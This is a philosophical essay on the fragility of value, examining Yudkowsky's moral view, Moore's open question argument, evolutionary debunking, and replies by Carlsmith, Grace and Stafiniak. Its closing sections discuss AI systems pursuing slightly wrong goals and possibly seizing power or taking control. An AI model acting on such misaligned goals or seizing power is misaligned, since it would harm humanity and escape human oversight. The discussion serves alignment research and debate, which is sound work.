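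This is close to realism, since killing would be wrong whatever anyone came to want. But human psychology determines which standard the word "right" refers to, and Yudkowsky denies that morality has any source outside humanity. He also thinks no moral argument could persuade a mind that wants only paperclips. A realist can say that such a mind is mistaken about what is good, but on Yudkowsky's view it need not have any mistaken belief about what is right, because it chooses what to do by a different standard.

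Yudkowsky offers this as an answer to Moore's *open question* argument, which is that "good" has no definition because, whatever definition someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows everything in our standard or can write it all down, so a description of it and the word "right" can refer to the same thing without our realising it. That would explain why the question seems open. This account doesn't give a paperclip maximiser any reason to adopt our standard, but Yudkowsky does not think anything could.

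He also remarks in *The Meaning of Right* that "the whole is the sum of the parts". He seems to mean only that no single deeper principle underlies happiness, survival, justice and the rest. If he meant that the values of the parts add up, the remark would be hard to reconcile with his claim that losing any one of several things would leave the future empty.

Both views also allow us to be wrong about which parts of a good state are necessary. Yudkowsky's standard includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them, so his present opinions only approximate it. A realist can add that a great good might have a necessary part that no argument would lead any human to care about. On Yudkowsky's view, the absence of that part would take nothing away from what humans call good.

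Fallibility matters more if value is fragile. If a great good has six necessary parts and we have an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each, our chance of recognising all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of how such mistakes could go unnoticed. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" would be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but would lose nearly all its potential value if autonomy and growth matter too, and its inhabitants would be equally content in either case.

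### Whether our judgements are evidence

The second and third premises rest mostly on judgements about imagined losses. We picture a mind replaying one experience, or the emotion of the symphony without the notes, and little of value seems to be left. These judgements may reflect only human taste.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this kind of worry with a thought experiment based on the work of the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* treats natural selection like the pill. Applied to boredom, it would run roughly like this:

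1. We judge the endless replay to be nearly worthless because natural selection made us dislike repetition.
2. Selection did this because exploring helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not variety has any value in itself.
3. Therefore, our judgement is not evidence that variety has value in itself.

*Value is Fragile* contains most of the material for this argument. Yudkowsky says there that natural selection turned aims that were useful for reproduction into emotions that we now have whether or not they are useful. This gives us a reason to doubt that boredom reveals anything about value. Selection might also explain why we care about real discoveries and real friends, since an animal content with imaginary food would starve. Our responses to symphonies are probably only by-products of selection, but by-products may be no better guide to the truth.

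The size of the loss is especially open to doubt. Even if variety has value in itself, natural selection could easily have made our boredom much stronger than that value deserves. The claim that the replay loses 95 per cent of the value requires the strength of our reaction to be accurate, not just its direction.

Realists have several replies to debunking arguments. Some of these arguments target all our values at once. Sharon Street, for example, argues that knowing the truth about value would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so our values are very unlikely to track it. Some philosophers answer that arguments like this prove too much, because they would also undermine beliefs in other areas. Dale and Saad add that when an argument threatens a large share of our beliefs, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up the beliefs. A person can, for instance, be more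 certain that agony is bad than of any theory about how values evolved.

This reply gives the realist little help with boredom, because we could give up one belief about repetition and keep the rest of our values almost unchanged. Debunking arguments can be selective in this way. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. If evolution also undermines our dislike of repetition but not our belief that happiness is good, the replay may be an excellent future.

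A realist might also say that natural selection could have led us close to the truth about value without favoring true beliefs about value as such. If health and companionship really are good, creatures that evolved to value them will be right about a great deal. But this argument assumes that we already know some of what is good. It also doesn't help much in judging fragility, since the usefulness of exploring new things doesn't make it likely that a future without novelty would be worthless.

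A better reply is to test each judgement against our other beliefs about value. Yudkowsky recommends something like this. He points out that we have to use our own minds even to conclude that they are untrustworthy, but he doesn't think we should obey every intuition. Someone who feels disgust at interracial marriage can examine that feeling in light of everything else they value and reject it. The judgement about the symphony does fairly well on this test. We can explain why the emotion is worth less without the music, since it no longer has anything to fit. It is harder to say what is wrong with repeating a good experience, other than that it is repetition.

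A subjectivist has less to worry about, because our reactions don't need to track anything beyond our own attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. An evolutionary argument could hardly debunk our beliefs about etiquette, since we already think our attitudes settle what is polite. Street herself concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes. So although desires and realist values can have the same structure, our horror at the replay is good evidence that it conflicts with what we want, but much weaker evidence that it would be bad whatever we wanted.

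Not everyone shares the horror. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a decent number of people, including various friends of his, endorse repeating the best experiences forever, or having them without any contact with reality, though he admits that his social circles are unusual. A simple subjectivist can say that the replay would be good for these friends and bad for Yudkowsky, but a realist has to say that somebody is mistaken, and needs some reason to think it is the friends.

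### Many goods, each of them fragile

Good states could be plentiful even if every one of them is fragile. In *The Ideal*, Moore says that great goods are so numerous that any whole containing all of them would be vastly complex. Suppose a world contains a hundred unrelated goods, each worth 1 and each with three necessary parts. Losing a part that only one good needs would destroy that good and reduce the world's value by 1 per cent. A single loss would destroy most of the world's value only if most of the goods needed the missing part.

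Consciousness may be such a part. Moore thinks the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know or can imagine, and both require a conscious mind. But he allows that the best whole might contain none of the goods we know.

This possibility means that the fragility of the goods we know does not establish Yudkowsky's claim that a future will be nearly worthless unless it inherits human values in detail. The realist's argument is about what happens when a particular good state loses a part, whereas Yudkowsky's claim covers every future that human values do not shape. Even if losing a part would destroy most of that state's value, very different states could also be good. To reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, a realist would have to add either that humans already value all the great goods, or that agents with other values will almost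 never produce the great goods that humans do not value.

A realist seems to have little reason to believe that humans already value everything that is greatly good. Even the goods we do value might not require human values. At the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky lists some features of a future worth having, including sentient beings, enjoyable experiences that don't just repeat, learning, discovery and free choice. An alien species could evolve to care about all of these without inheriting anything from us. Carlsmith makes a similar point, joking that Yudkowsky's claim insults dolphins, bonobos and the nearest aliens.

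Whether other agents would produce great goods depends partly on how many such goods there are and how demanding they are. Suppose that there are 1,000 kinds of great good, that each requires ten features, and that a future has a one-in-ten chance of including each feature. The chance of getting a given kind is one in ten billion, and the chance of getting at least one of the 1,000 kinds is at most one in ten million. If each kind instead requires five features, each with a one-in-two chance, a future will contain about 31 kinds on average. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. The existence of other goods therefore means that we can't infer that alien futures would be bad from the fragility of the goods we know, but it doesn't show that those futures would be good.

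A great good could be a narrow target that many agents still hit, because agents do not choose futures at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet powered flight is common because engineers tried to achieve it.

Yudkowsky would reply that most possible minds will not aim at what is good. Realism alone does not rule this out, because a fact about what is good need not influence anybody. A paperclip maximiser might even know that its future is worthless and carry on making paperclips. A more hopeful realist has to add that minds that reason well tend to discover what is good and care about it.

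Stafiniak (2026) defends a view of this kind in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay written with the AI model Claude. Stafiniak argues that a mind able to recognise itself and others as having perspectives can discover facts about value by reflecting on what it is to have a perspective. Stafiniak also claims that value can be fragile only if realism is false, and supports this with a dilemma. If human values would converge after enough reflection, they would do so from starting points as different as Aztec child sacrifice and modern human rights, so small errors would not matter. If they would not converge, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss.

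Neither half of the dilemma shows that realism excludes fragility. People could come to recognise the same good state from many different starting points, and that state could still lose most of its value without one of its parts. If human values would not converge, a realist can still say that some states are good and that some people will never recognise them. Stafiniak is right about the narrower point that if reflection reliably led minds to the good, small errors in their initial values would be much less dangerous.

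### How much small differences in values matter

The dispute over Yudkowsky's claim has mostly concerned such errors. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that nearly any difference between an AI's values and ours would be disastrous. In the standard examples, she points out, someone writes down what is good and leaves out something as basic as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. An AI that learned about faces from examples would also make mistakes, but most of the faces it produced would probably still look like faces. An AI that learned human values from examples might do similarly well.

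One reply to Grace is that "fragile" here describes how sensitive the outcome is to a certain kind of change. Nobody can say how sensitive it is without specifying the change and what happens afterwards, including how powerful the AI is and whether people can correct it. The simplest version of the calculation is

expected fraction lost = chance that the part goes missing × fraction lost without it

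Suppose that losing variety would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value. If a handwritten list of goals has a 60 per cent chance of omitting variety, the expected loss is 57 per cent. If a system that learns from examples has only a 1 per cent chance of omitting it, the expected loss is 0.95 per cent. The good is equally fragile in both cases. Moore's principle bears only on how much value an omission would destroy, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky.

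Carlsmith considers a more general reason to expect small differences in values to matter. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary situations but disagree about which situation is best when a very powerful agent searches a huge range of unusual ones. High exam marks usually go with understanding, for example, but someone who considered every possible way of producing high marks would find many that involve no understanding. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about most everyday acts of kindness, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

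As that example shows, the same reasoning applies between human beings. If an AI whose values differ slightly from mine would create a future that is worthless to me, Carlsmith asks why another person with the same power wouldn't do so too. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as little better than paperclips. Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that I can trust only myself, and perhaps only my present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

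One could avoid the conclusion by arguing that human values would converge after reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended adequately. Realism offers another way out, because if what is good does not depend on whose values we consult, two people's ideal futures could differ greatly and both be excellent, just as two very different symphonies can be. Each person might be wrong to think the other's future worthless. But this helps only if there are many great goods and both people's values lead to some of them, which realism does not guarantee.

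Carlsmith returned to the question in 2025, when he was about to start work at Anthropic, an AI company. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He grants for the sake of argument that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would create a world that is roughly valueless by human standards. But he denies that an AI's motives must therefore be exactly right, because we don't have to build AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own in this way. We could instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

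Carlsmith compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty", a slightly different trait that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two AIs will behave differently in some situations, but this is catastrophic only if the second AI actually meets a situation where it does something disastrous. Similarly, a program that recognises cats can be reliable enough to use even if it misclassifies some odd images that would not fool a person. Carlsmith does not find this very reassuring, because he thinks strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that relying on them to keep a smarter-than-human AI from taking control would be extremely dangerous.
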